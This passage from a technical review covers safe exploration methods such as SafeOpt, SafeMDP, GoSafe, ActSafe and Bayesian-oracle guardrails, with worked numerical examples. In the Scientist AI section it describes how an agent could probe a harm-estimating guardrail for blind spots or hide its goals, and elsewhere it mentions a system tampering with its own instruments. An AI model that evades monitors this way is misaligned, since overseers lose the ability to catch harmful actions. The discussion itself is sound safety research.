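Allowing a limited number of failures makes sense if the evaluations this saves are worth more than the damage the failures do. In one of the tests by Marco and colleagues, the task was to compress a neural network to less than 15 kilobytes without losing accuracy. A network that was too large did no harm beyond using up the 25 minutes that every training run takes. With 5 failures allowed in 20 runs, the search found a network of 12.4 kilobytes with an error rate of 0.76%. Another test simulated a cart balancing a pole. On real hardware, someone would have had to reset the cart after each failure.

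This calculation requires an upper limit on the damage from any one failure. Xu and colleagues allow a compressor to overheat slightly for a short time, but severe overheating can damage the motor's insulation or raise the pressure beyond what the vessel can bear. Their rule limits the probability that violations exceed the allowed total, but not by how much. The model also has to predict how hot the compressor will run at an untested setting, and its predictions are least reliable outside the tested region.

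An independent cutoff makes the calculation safer. If an emergency stop ends the run whenever the cart strays too far, every failure has roughly the same minor consequences, whatever the model predicted. A drug that a patient has already swallowed can't be stopped in a comparable way.

### Simulators and cheaper tests

Simulators and analytical models can provide some information about harm without causing any. Stenger and colleagues list several ways to use a simulator in controller tuning. A fast simulator can become part of the probabilistic model, and a slow one can serve as a second, less accurate source of readings. Any simulator can also suggest the starting setting, and an analytical model can supply constraints such as a required stability margin.

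Using a simulator to supply the prior average eases the conflict because it can raise the predicted value without changing σ. If a simulator predicted 2 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 3 in the worked example, the lower end of the band at x = 3 would rise from −1.98 to about 1, and the rule would allow the test there, which is worth 2.31 nats. But this certificate depends on the simulator alone, so the standard deviation has to be large enough to cover the simulator's errors.

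Girbés-Juan and colleagues model those errors explicitly. With ḡ(x) for the simulated safety measure, they write the real one as

g(x) = (1 + θ₁) ḡ(x) + θ₂ + φ(x)

where θ₁ is an unknown error of scale, θ₂ an unknown offset, and φ a Gaussian process for whatever remains. A few real tests are enough to estimate θ₁ and θ₂, and the correction then applies to every setting. This is efficient if the simulator has the right shape. If it has the wrong shape, good agreement near the first tests lends false support to its predictions elsewhere.

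They tried this on a small line-following robot, tuning its speed and steering gain to minimize lap time. They simulated one circuit over a dense grid of settings to obtain ḡ, then ran the search on a different circuit with a slightly altered robot. The search started well inside the safety limit, moved up to it and stopped there, at the best lap time it allowed. The second circuit was also simulated, so the test shows that the method can handle the differences they built in, but not whether it can handle those between a simulation and a real robot.

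A cheaper, less dangerous version of the experiment can reduce σ at the risky setting. Suppose a scaled-down test at x = 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with the real experiment and gives the result the model predicted. The standard deviation at x = 1 then falls from 0.80 to 0.42, and the lower end of the band rises from −0.39 to 0.36, which is enough to certify the real experiment. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower end rises only to −0.25. Overestimating the correlation produces false certificates, as it does with data borrowed from another machine.

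### Measurements that change before harm occurs

Early-warning measurements help when failure is abrupt. A yes-or-no outcome gives the model nothing to learn from until the first failure, but a related quantity may change gradually well inside the safe region. Girbés-Juan and colleagues suggest two such quantities for control systems. One is rapid fluctuation in the control signal, which grows as a loop approaches instability. The other is the peak size of the error or the control signal, which shows how close a sensor or motor is to its range limit.

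For the line-following robot, the experimenters combined the average tracking error with the rapid part of the steering commands and took the logarithm. They required the result to stay below 1.8. The robot could then learn how risky a speed was without ever losing the line. But the experimenters chose the weights and the limit themselves, and the certificate covers only the combined number. The search therefore has no protection if the robot can lose the line while that number is still low.

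### Knowing which direction is dangerous

Sometimes the user knows that raising one variable never reduces harm, as with the dose and toxicity of many drugs. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, split each setting into a safety variable s, such as the dose, and everything else, x, such as the patient's age. They assume that harm never decreases as s rises and that s = 0 is safe for every x. Because the function now measures harm, h is an upper limit.

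Under these assumptions, the search can reach every safe setting. If a dose is safe for some patient type, all lower doses are safe for that type too, so the search can start from zero and climb without an unsafe strip cutting off a safe region. For each patient type x, the algorithm finds the highest dose s whose upper confidence bound does not exceed the limit, then evaluates the most uncertain of these settings. Unlike with SafeOpt, the required number of rounds does not grow with the number of reachable settings, and the theorem also holds for continuous ranges.

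The practical gain was smaller. In one simulated trial, toxicity was 1/(1 + e^(−5·dose·age)) in scaled units and had to stay below 0.9, so the highest safe dose fell from 0.44 at age 1 to 0.22 at age 2. The new algorithm respected the limit, as did SafeOpt and a rule that always tests the most uncertain safe setting, and all three mapped the safe region about equally well. The new algorithm tended to have the lowest regret and needed much less computing time than SafeOpt. The true functions in these tests were all monotone, which made the problem easier for SafeOpt too.

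That method requires harm and benefit to rise together, which fails for many drug combinations because their benefit may peak at a middle dose. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) requires only the harm to be monotone. The user also supplies the fastest rate at which benefit can rise with s and the slowest rate at which harm can rise.

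These rates let the algorithm stop raising a dose before harm reaches the limit. Suppose s = 0.4 is the highest certified dose of one drug in a combination, harm there is at least 0.2, and the limit is 0.3. If harm rises by at least 0.5 per unit of dose, no dose above 0.6 can be safe. If the benefit is at most 0.5 at every certified dose and rises by at most 1 per unit above 0.4, it can't exceed 0.7 at any dose that might still be safe. Once another combination has a proven benefit of 0.75, the algorithm drops this one without testing higher doses.

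In a simulated two-drug trial, the new algorithm made no unsafe evaluations, and its average regret fell steadily. SafeOpt-MC and the rule that always tests the most uncertain setting kept returning to poor combinations, so their simulated patients received worse doses during the trial. Both still identified the best dose of one drug for each dose of the other about as well as the new algorithm did.

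The slowest rate at which harm can rise is the harder of the two rates to specify. The regret bound grows with their ratio, and Losalka and Scarlett argue that some requirement of this kind is unavoidable. If a toxicity curve stays nearly flat over a wide range of doses and then climbs steeply, its slowest rate is close to zero. The bound is then almost useless, and the climb is hard to predict from early readings.

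## Caution across several possible models of the world

SafeOpt certifies settings using one kernel, and therefore one family of smooth functions, but the real machine's behavior may fall outside that family. A more general approach keeps several rival theories of how the system works, weights each by how well it has predicted the data, and judges an action by the worst harm that any still-plausible theory predicts. The theories can be of any kind, including ones with sudden jumps. SafeOpt does something similar within its one family, since the lower end of its confidence band is roughly the worst value among the plausible functions.

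### Three theories and one proposed action

A theory here assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every action. The method works like this:

1. Give each theory a prior weight before seeing any data, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. After each observation, multiply each theory's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The result is the posterior weight.
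3. For a proposed action, look up the probability of harm under each theory.
4. Drop the theories that fall below a plausibility cut-off, and take the highest harm probability among the rest.
5. Reject the action if this figure exceeds the tolerated level.

Suppose that three theories remain after some data:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability of the action | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
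| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The average harm probability is the sum of the last column, about 0.023. A rule that allows an average risk of up to 3% would permit the action, even though the risk is 90% under theory C. The maximum harm probability depends on the plausibility cut-off. It is 0.001 if only A passes, 0.05 if A and B pass, and 0.9 if all three do.

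If someone takes the action and no harm follows, C's weight drops from 2% to about 0.2%, and the average harm probability falls from 2.3% to 0.7%. The uncertainty depends on the outcome, unlike in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel.

### Bounds on the true risk

The maximum estimate across theories is an upper limit on the probability of harm if the true theory is among those counted. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority, but the most pessimistic member's estimate is always at least as high as the right member's. It is hard to decide which theories are too implausible to count. The paper's theorems assume a countable, possibly infinite, list of theories that includes the true one with a prior weight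 above zero.

The simpler theorem covers independent observations from one fixed distribution. If no two theories on the list make identical predictions, the true theory's weight tends to 1, so it is the largest after some number N of observations. The rule picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. After N observations, this theory's weight is no larger than the true theory's, but its product is at least as large, so its harm probability is at least as high. In the example, the rule picks C and reports 0.9 without a cut-off. The theorem gives no value for N, so a user cannot tell when the bound starts to hold.

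Data from an agent that learns as it acts are not independent, because each result changes what the agent does next. The true theory may then never dominate, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its prior value. Bengio and colleagues explain this by comparing 1 divided by that weight to a share price. The price does not rise on average, so the larger a rise is, the rarer it must be.

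The second rule ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If

c < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list at every step. The highest harm probability on the list is then an upper limit for every action at every time.

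In the example, the fractions are 1 for A, 0.082 for B and 0.02 for C. Suppose each theory began with a weight of one third. For 90% confidence, the cut-off c must be below 0.033, so 0.03 is allowed, which removes C and gives a bound of 0.05. For 95% confidence, c must be below 0.017, so C stays and the bound rises to 0.9.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. It had ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to an option's average payoff, and every payoff also included random noise. The player sought high payoffs, but if a payoff exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the game ended. A game lasted at most 25 rounds, and they averaged the results over 10,000 games.

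One experiment compared four guardrails, rules that block any action whose estimated harm probability exceeds a threshold. One guardrail used the average over theories, two used the rules for independent and dependent data, and a "cheating" one used the true theory. With a low threshold, the cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions. With a threshold of 0.1, it often failed to prevent them, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

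The rule for dependent data was very sensitive to c. With c near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With c near 0, it blocked almost every action, which gave few explosions but little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data, whose independence assumption did not hold in this game, was about as restrictive as the first rule with a low c.

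The hidden list has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem gives 90% confidence only if c is below 0.0001 and gives no guarantee if c is above about 0.001. With large values of c, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was 0.5.

The game also favoured the average because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the agent's prior, which makes the average the correct probability given the data. A worst-case rule should help most when the prior is wrong, which this experiment did not test.

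### Agents that try everything

The bandit's guardrails only block actions, but an agent that also has to learn must decide when to try something new. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how dangerous an ambitious learning goal can be. It considers asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually act as well as possible given their situation at that point, in every environment a computer could simulate.

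Such an agent can never stop experimenting. However often an action has failed, one more try would earn maximal reward forever in some computable environment, and the agent has to do well in that environment too. So it repeats every recognizable course of action infinitely often. If one of them has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is close to zero.

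The theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recognizable opportunity to cause it remains. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacity, because an autopilot that can no longer crash its plane, for example, has lost most of its control over the plane. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever. A slightly weaker version applies to agents that are optimal only on average over time.

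The result concerns infinite time, so it gives no estimate of when the disaster would happen. It also does not apply to agents with a more modest goal, such as SafeOpt, which looks only for the best setting in its safely reachable set. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. By never testing this, he gave up asymptotic optimality.

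Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or a program with a safe record. Mentee hands control to the mentor when the expected information gain from the result is large. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that deduct 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own predictions, because only its exploration is safe.

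### Pessimism that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, close that gap by also making the agent pessimistic when it acts alone. The agent takes world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover more than a fraction κ of the posterior weight. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. With the weights in the example, the agent takes only A at κ = 0.85, A and B at κ = 0.95, and all three at κ = 0.99.

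At every step, the agent also samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior. The mentor acts in the agent's place if the sampled mentor's value in the sampled world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action:

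1 − (1 − κ)/w_E

Here w_E is the prior weight of a "doom" model, which matches the real world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish it from the true model, so its weight stays in fixed proportion to the true model's weight, which is unlikely to fall close to zero. If κ is close enough to 1, the doom model stays in the selected set. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers to the mentor.

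If w_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires κ = 0.99999. The other conditions are:

- The agent's model set contains the true world and the matching doom model, which limits how hard E may be to compute.
- Its set of mentor models contains the mentor's real policy.
- Real rewards are never zero, although the agent considers zero possible.
- The mentor can be trusted not to cause E, because the theorem covers only the agent's own actions.

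The designers don't have to define E, so the theorem can cover harms that nobody specified. But it applies to unprecedented events in general, including successes. The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, although heads gives twice the reward. The pessimistic agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high κ is.

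### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes applying Bayesian caution to powerful AI agents, which plan and act on their own. Its "Scientist AI" would predict events without pursuing goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the harm from each action an agent proposes, and block or replace the action if the estimate crossed a threshold. The paper does not settle whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals.

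In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true given a fixed body of evidence. The data record most sources as "someone claimed x" instead of "x", so that the Predictor treats people's goals and opinions as things to explain, not as its own. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects after deployment.

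The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the proposed output. If the probability of harm is 5% with the output and 1% without it, the excess is about 1.65. The system gives no prediction when the excess is above a chosen threshold. The probabilities come from a single posterior, so they correspond to the average of 0.023 in the three-theory example, not the worst case of 0.9.

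The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The reasoning is that serious harm would need many coordinated errors, which are rare among possible Predictors and which training does not reward. The argument assumes this rarity, and it lists requirements for converting sources into statements but gives no algorithm. It also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. These mistakes matter most in safe exploration, where the dangerous action is usually one that nobody has tried.

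Nobody has yet published a test of the Scientist AI guardrail on a capable agent, as far as the work listed by LawZero shows. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in 2025 to build the system. Its list includes an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances of their own internal activations, but that experiment does not test the guardrail. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and the guardrail is to be the first application.

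An agent may also search for a guardrail's blind spots. If the guardrail misses one dangerous action in 1,000, independently each time, an agent that can keep proposing variants has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it within 1,000 attempts. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the guardrail with independent verification and operational controls, which makes safety less dependent on one estimator.

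### A missing theory, an impossible sum and a paralysed agent

The bounds above fail if the true theory is not on the list. If C is true but nobody thought of it, A and B have weights of 0.92 and 0.08, and the bound is at most 0.05, however low the cut-off, while the real risk is 0.9. More data may not reveal the error, because with independent observations the weight moves to the listed theories whose predictions are closest to the truth overall, and these can still be badly wrong about one untried action.

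A broader list of models is more likely to include the true one. Cohen and Hutter allow every world model that a computer could simulate, which makes it nearly harmless to assume that the list includes the true model. But a broader list also leaves less prior weight for each model. If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million, 95% confidence requires a cut-off below 0.00000005, and almost any model that predicts harm can then block an action.

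Some errors remain possible even when the list of theories includes the true one. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when the instruments record harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the instruments work, but if a thermometer sticks at a safe value while a reactor overheats, the data favour the wrong theory. A low enough cut-off keeps both theories on the list until the first such failure, so a system that counts tampering with its instruments as harm could still avoid the first instance of tampering.

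Computation is the next obstacle. The bandit had 1,024 theories, which a computer can check one by one, but with 100 features instead of ten it would have about 10³⁰, too many to check. Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as an idealization that is tractable only for very simple sets of models. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior, but that introduces errors the bounds do not cover. Finding the worst plausible theory is even harder, because it may have so little weight that random sampling rarely produces it.

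Paralysis would remain even with unlimited computing power, because a theory that predicts disaster only for one untried action fits any amount of data until somebody tries that action. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Deferring to a mentor can end the paralysis, because a mentor who takes the action safely makes the theory that predicts disaster much less plausible. The first trial then falls to the mentor, and in the three-theory example it still carries an average risk of 2.3%, unless the mentor knows something that the theories leave out.

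## Exploring when actions change the state of the system

SafeOpt assumes that evaluating a setting does not change the system, so the next evaluation can use any setting certified as safe. This assumption fails for a driving robot, because each move determines where it can go next. A rover can roll gently into a steep-sided crater without violating any limit, but its mission ends there if it cannot climb out.

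*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes safe states from feasible ones. A state is safe if it satisfies the constraints now, and feasible if the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, will also keep satisfying them from then on. A trap is a state that is safe but not feasible.

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward, and a rule for which state comes next. That rule depends only on the current state and action.

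A rover is exploring a block of four squares, A, B, C and D, with heights 3, 3, 1 and 2. Each square borders the next, and D borders A. The rover can drop any distance but can climb only one level per move. If it drops from B into C, it can't climb straight back to B, but it can return to A through D. If D had height 3, the rover would be trapped in C. A rover that doesn't yet know D's height should therefore stay out of C, even though the drop itself does no damage.

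### SafeMDP step by step

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this problem. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the rover knows exactly where each action leads. What it doesn't know is the safety value g(s) of each state s, which must not fall below the threshold h. A Gaussian process models g, and the rover can take a noisy reading of it at any state it visits. A new state must pass three tests before the rover may enter it:

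1. **Certified.** SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule certifies the new state from a state already in the safe set.
2. **Reachable.** A single action leads to the new state from the current safe set.
3. **Returnable.** A path leads from the new state back to the current safe set, and every state along it is certified. The path may be many moves long.

In the four-square example, C is returnable only once the model predicts with high confidence that the rover can climb from C to D and from D to A.

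SafeMDP then picks the expander with the widest confidence interval. The rover drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a reading and updates the model. These steps repeat until every expander's interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. The seed set can be a single state if some action there leaves the rover in place.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never visits an unsafe state, and after a finite number of readings it has certified everything that any algorithm with accuracy ε could certify without entering a trap. The formula for this number is almost the same as SafeOpt's. It leaves out the driving between readings, which can be long because the rule ignores distance when it picks the next target. GoOSE, the later algorithm that expands only towards settings an optimizer proposes, can also steer a rover, and Turchetta and colleagues compared it with SafeMDP on Mars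 terrain.

### A rover on Martian terrain

The SafeMDP experiment used real elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could move up, down, left or right, and could climb slopes of up to 30°. Turchetta and colleagues set the threshold at 25°, so the rover could climb at most 47 centimetres per move. It started on flat ground between a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave.

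In 525 iterations SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. Four other explorers did worse:

- One checked slopes but not the way back, and it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.
- One ignored the safety threshold, crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
- One moved at random and also attempted an unsafe move after a while.
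- One used both checks but measured the most uncertain safe move instead of an expander. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

The experiment covers one patch of ground and departs from the theorem in two ways. The algorithm certified moves as safe directly from the confidence band, and Turchetta and colleagues fixed the band's multiplier at a small constant meant to keep each step safe, not the whole run. They also had to tune the kernel to get safe and satisfactory exploration on a one-metre grid, which a rover on unfamiliar ground could not do safely.

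### Getting home with a stated probability

The idea of guaranteeing a way back comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). Standard exploration methods assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. This assumption fails when a mistake is irreversible, such as crashing a helicopter. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the learner to policies that preserve ergodicity with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. If an operator recalled the machine at a random moment, some policy would have to return it to its starting state with at least that probability.

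Unlike SafeMDP, this definition allows actions with random results. Safety is then a property of the whole policy, so it no longer makes sense to label individual states or actions as safe. For example, if an action breaks the machine 1% of the time, a policy can use it 22 times and still have at least an 80% chance of getting home, but not 23 times.

Moldovan and Abbeel also require a single return policy that works well enough across all the possible worlds, because a machine can know that a way back exists without knowing which way to go. Suppose the only road home leads north in one possible world and west in another, and both worlds are equally likely. The machine is certain that it could get home, but it doesn't know whether to go north or west.

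Deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter requirement that a computer can check efficiently. They first find the best return policy, then the most informative outward policy that meets the stricter requirement. Their simulated rover explored two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much its uncertainty about the terrain heights, measured by entropy, fell.

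| Safety level | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety level of 1 was impossible on this terrain. The safety levels are also weaker guarantees than they seem. The algorithm treats the rover's current position as home each time it plans a step, so a 2% risk of not getting back can recur many times in 15,000 steps.

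Safe planning at the 0.98 level took about 6 seconds per step, compared with 1.6 seconds for unconstrained exploration. SafeMDP needs less computation because it checks separately whether a state is safe and whether the agent can return from it, which works only because its moves are deterministic.

### Trying a risky controller with a safe one in reserve

SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap between settings. With robots, there is a way around this, because a computer can monitor an experiment while it runs. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) lets the robot try an uncertified controller and switches to a known safe backup controller if the robot's state gets too close to danger.

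GoSafe works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt on the controller settings, always starting the robot from the same state.
2. It varies the starting state as well, to learn from which states each safe controller can keep the robot out of trouble.
3. It tries controllers outside the safe set. If the robot reaches the edge of the region from which a backup can recover it, the backup takes over, and the algorithm marks the attempt as stopped. If the run ends without intervention, the new controller is safe, and SafeOpt can explore around it.

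A stopped attempt doesn't prove that the controller would have failed. GoSafe therefore allows another try if the region covered by backups later grows.

GoSafe is provably safe with probability at least 1 − δ, under the usual assumptions about the norm and the slope. It also finds the overall best controller, provided that this controller never takes the robot to the edge of the largest region that backups can cover. If the best controller takes the robot through that edge on its way to a good position, the backup will interrupt it every time.

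Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, tuning two settings of the controller that balances the rod. After 20 experiments in the first stage and 100 in the second, GoSafe found a separate safe region in the third. The backup controller stopped most of the third-stage attempts early, and the rod never fell. The best controller in the new region was only slightly better than the one SafeOpt had found. Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization found a similar optimum in 28 experiments with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 experiments with 7 failures in another.

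The second stage is the bottleneck because it searches over controllers and starting states together. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes this bottleneck by reusing safe runs. If a controller completes a safe run, it is a valid backup for every state the robot passed through, because the rest of the run from that state was safe and how the robot got there doesn't matter. Each SafeOpt experiment therefore supplies a list of backups without further trials.

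Suppose that a recorded run, after passing through a certain state, never came closer than 0.5 to its safety limit, and that this margin shrinks by at most 2 per unit of distance between starting states. The same controller is then a valid backup from any state within 0.25 of the recorded one. If the robot can move up to 0.1 between measurements, it must switch to the backup by the time it is 0.15 away.

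GoSafeOpt needs a known limit on how far the state can move between measurements. Its constraints must also depend on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. If a constraint instead limits a total, such as an accumulated dose of radiation, switching controllers during a run can violate it even when each controller is safe on its own. Sukhija and colleagues report that GoSafeOpt beat SafeOpt in simulation and on a real robot arm with seven joints, which has too many state variables for GoSafe.

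### Learning how the system moves

SafeMDP assumes the result of every action is known, and GoSafe does not model the system's motion. Other methods learn the dynamics from data and plan with them. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) plans several steps ahead and requires, at every step, a feasible trajectory back to a region known to be safe. This extends returnability to machines that move continuously, and the guarantee holds with high probability. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) adds a proof that such a search also explores enough in finite time, and demonstrates the method on a car model.

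As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, apply the same caution to entire policies. ActSafe runs in episodes of T steps. A Gaussian process learns how the next state depends on the current state and action, and its confidence band defines a set of plausible dynamics f. Each step may incur a cost, such as 1 for a collision. With J(π, f) for the expected total cost of an episode under policy π, the safe set contains

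all policies π with J(π, f) ≤ d for every plausible f

where d is the cost budget. In its first phase ActSafe ignores the reward and runs the safe policy that should visit the states where the model is least certain. The new data narrow the band, and more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm switches to maximizing the reward.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the budget, and the final policy is within ε of the best one that careful expansion could reach. The proof requires a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, which is as hard to obtain as it is for SafeOpt. The required number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length T, so doubling T multiplies it by at least 64. The budget limits the average cost per episode, so if d is 5 and each collision costs 1, a policy that averages five collisions per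 episode counts as safe.

With Gaussian processes, ActSafe learned to control a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole in ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. A variant that planned with the average prediction and ignored uncertainty earned more reward but broke the limits. For simulated robots that navigate by camera image, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and used the networks' disagreement in place of the standard deviation. The theorem does not cover this version. In these simulations, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than earlier algorithms did, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward.

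*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe but conservative policy, derived from a simulator or old data, and keeps it as a backup. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the safety cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the backup policy took over right after that action. Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 10 and has used 6. It may explore if the estimate is 3, but the backup policy takes over immediately if the estimate is 5.

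SOOPER plans its exploration in a learned simulation that ends wherever the cautious policy would take over. From that point on, it counts only the reward the cautious policy could collect, which favours policies that don't need the cautious policy to take over. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER has no separate phase that ignores the task. Wendl and colleagues prove that its average loss per episode tends to zero.

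Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. In five runs, the car stayed within the constraint throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the conservative policy. However, the conservative policy has to be safe under every plausible model from the start, and each episode begins with a reset. They describe learning from one continuous run without resets as an open problem.

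Two other 2026 papers examine how far such a search can go. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with high probability, its method's initial safe policies still qualify in every later episode, so the method always has safe policies to try. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, alternate between finding the largest zone that is safe under the current model and using data from that zone to improve the model. They prove that this process converges, and on classic control tasks it converged within a few rounds without any safety violations.

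### When there is no safe policy to start from

All the guarantees above require a known safe starting point. One often exists, but it has to come from outside the search. Sukhija and colleagues suggest using simulators, physical models or controlled experiments to find one, and note that for a mobile robot, a controller that barely moves it may be enough.

Neural networks with random initial weights give no basis for such a choice. As and colleagues therefore let the camera-guided robots collect data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, before the safety requirement applied. They describe this as a supervised period in a controlled setting. With a real machine, somebody must be able to catch the robot or pay for the damage.

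In other cases no safe policy exists. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall across the road will hit it, whatever the driver does. *FAITH* (2026) identifies such states by the lowest peak harm that any policy could achieve from them, and it sets different goals for starting states that can be made safe and those that cannot. Finding out which starting states can be made safe can require many failures, so Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. Their method learns which starting conditions allow a safe policy while it trains a policy for them, and it covered over 50% more of the difficult conditions than the best earlier method.

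## Many dimensions and neural-network uncertainty estimates

SafeOpt works from a list of candidate settings and updates a confidence interval for each one in every round. With 50 values per parameter, the list has 2,500 entries for two parameters and 15.6 billion for six. Storing only the two ends of every interval for six parameters would take about 250 gigabytes. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the definitions of potential maximizers and expanders require such a list. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, consider SafeOpt difficult to apply to more than three parameters.

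More computing power would not solve the whole problem, because each reading also certifies a smaller share of the range as the number of parameters grows. If every parameter runs from −1 to 1 and the kernel's length scale is 1 in every direction, a reading of 2 at the centre certifies every setting within 0.82 of the centre, as in the worked example.

| Parameters | Settings at 50 values each | Share of the range one reading certifies | Typical distance between two random settings |
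|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 82% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 53% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 29% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 2.5% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 98 quadrillion | 0.03% | 2.6 |

A coarser list makes the problem worse. A list of about a million settings allows ten values per parameter with six parameters, but only four values with ten parameters. Those four values lie 0.67 apart, so a reading of 2 can certify neighbours that differ in one parameter but not those that differ in two, which are 0.94 away. The sound β of 5.7 certifies only settings within 0.32, so the search never leaves its seed.

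### Searching without a full grid

In 2017, Duivenvoorden and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed list with a particle swarm, a group of candidate settings that move through the continuous range towards high scores. The algorithm can check the usual certificate at every position, so the change does not weaken safety. But a swarm can miss the one expander that opens up a better region, so SafeOpt's guarantee of full exploration no longer applies.

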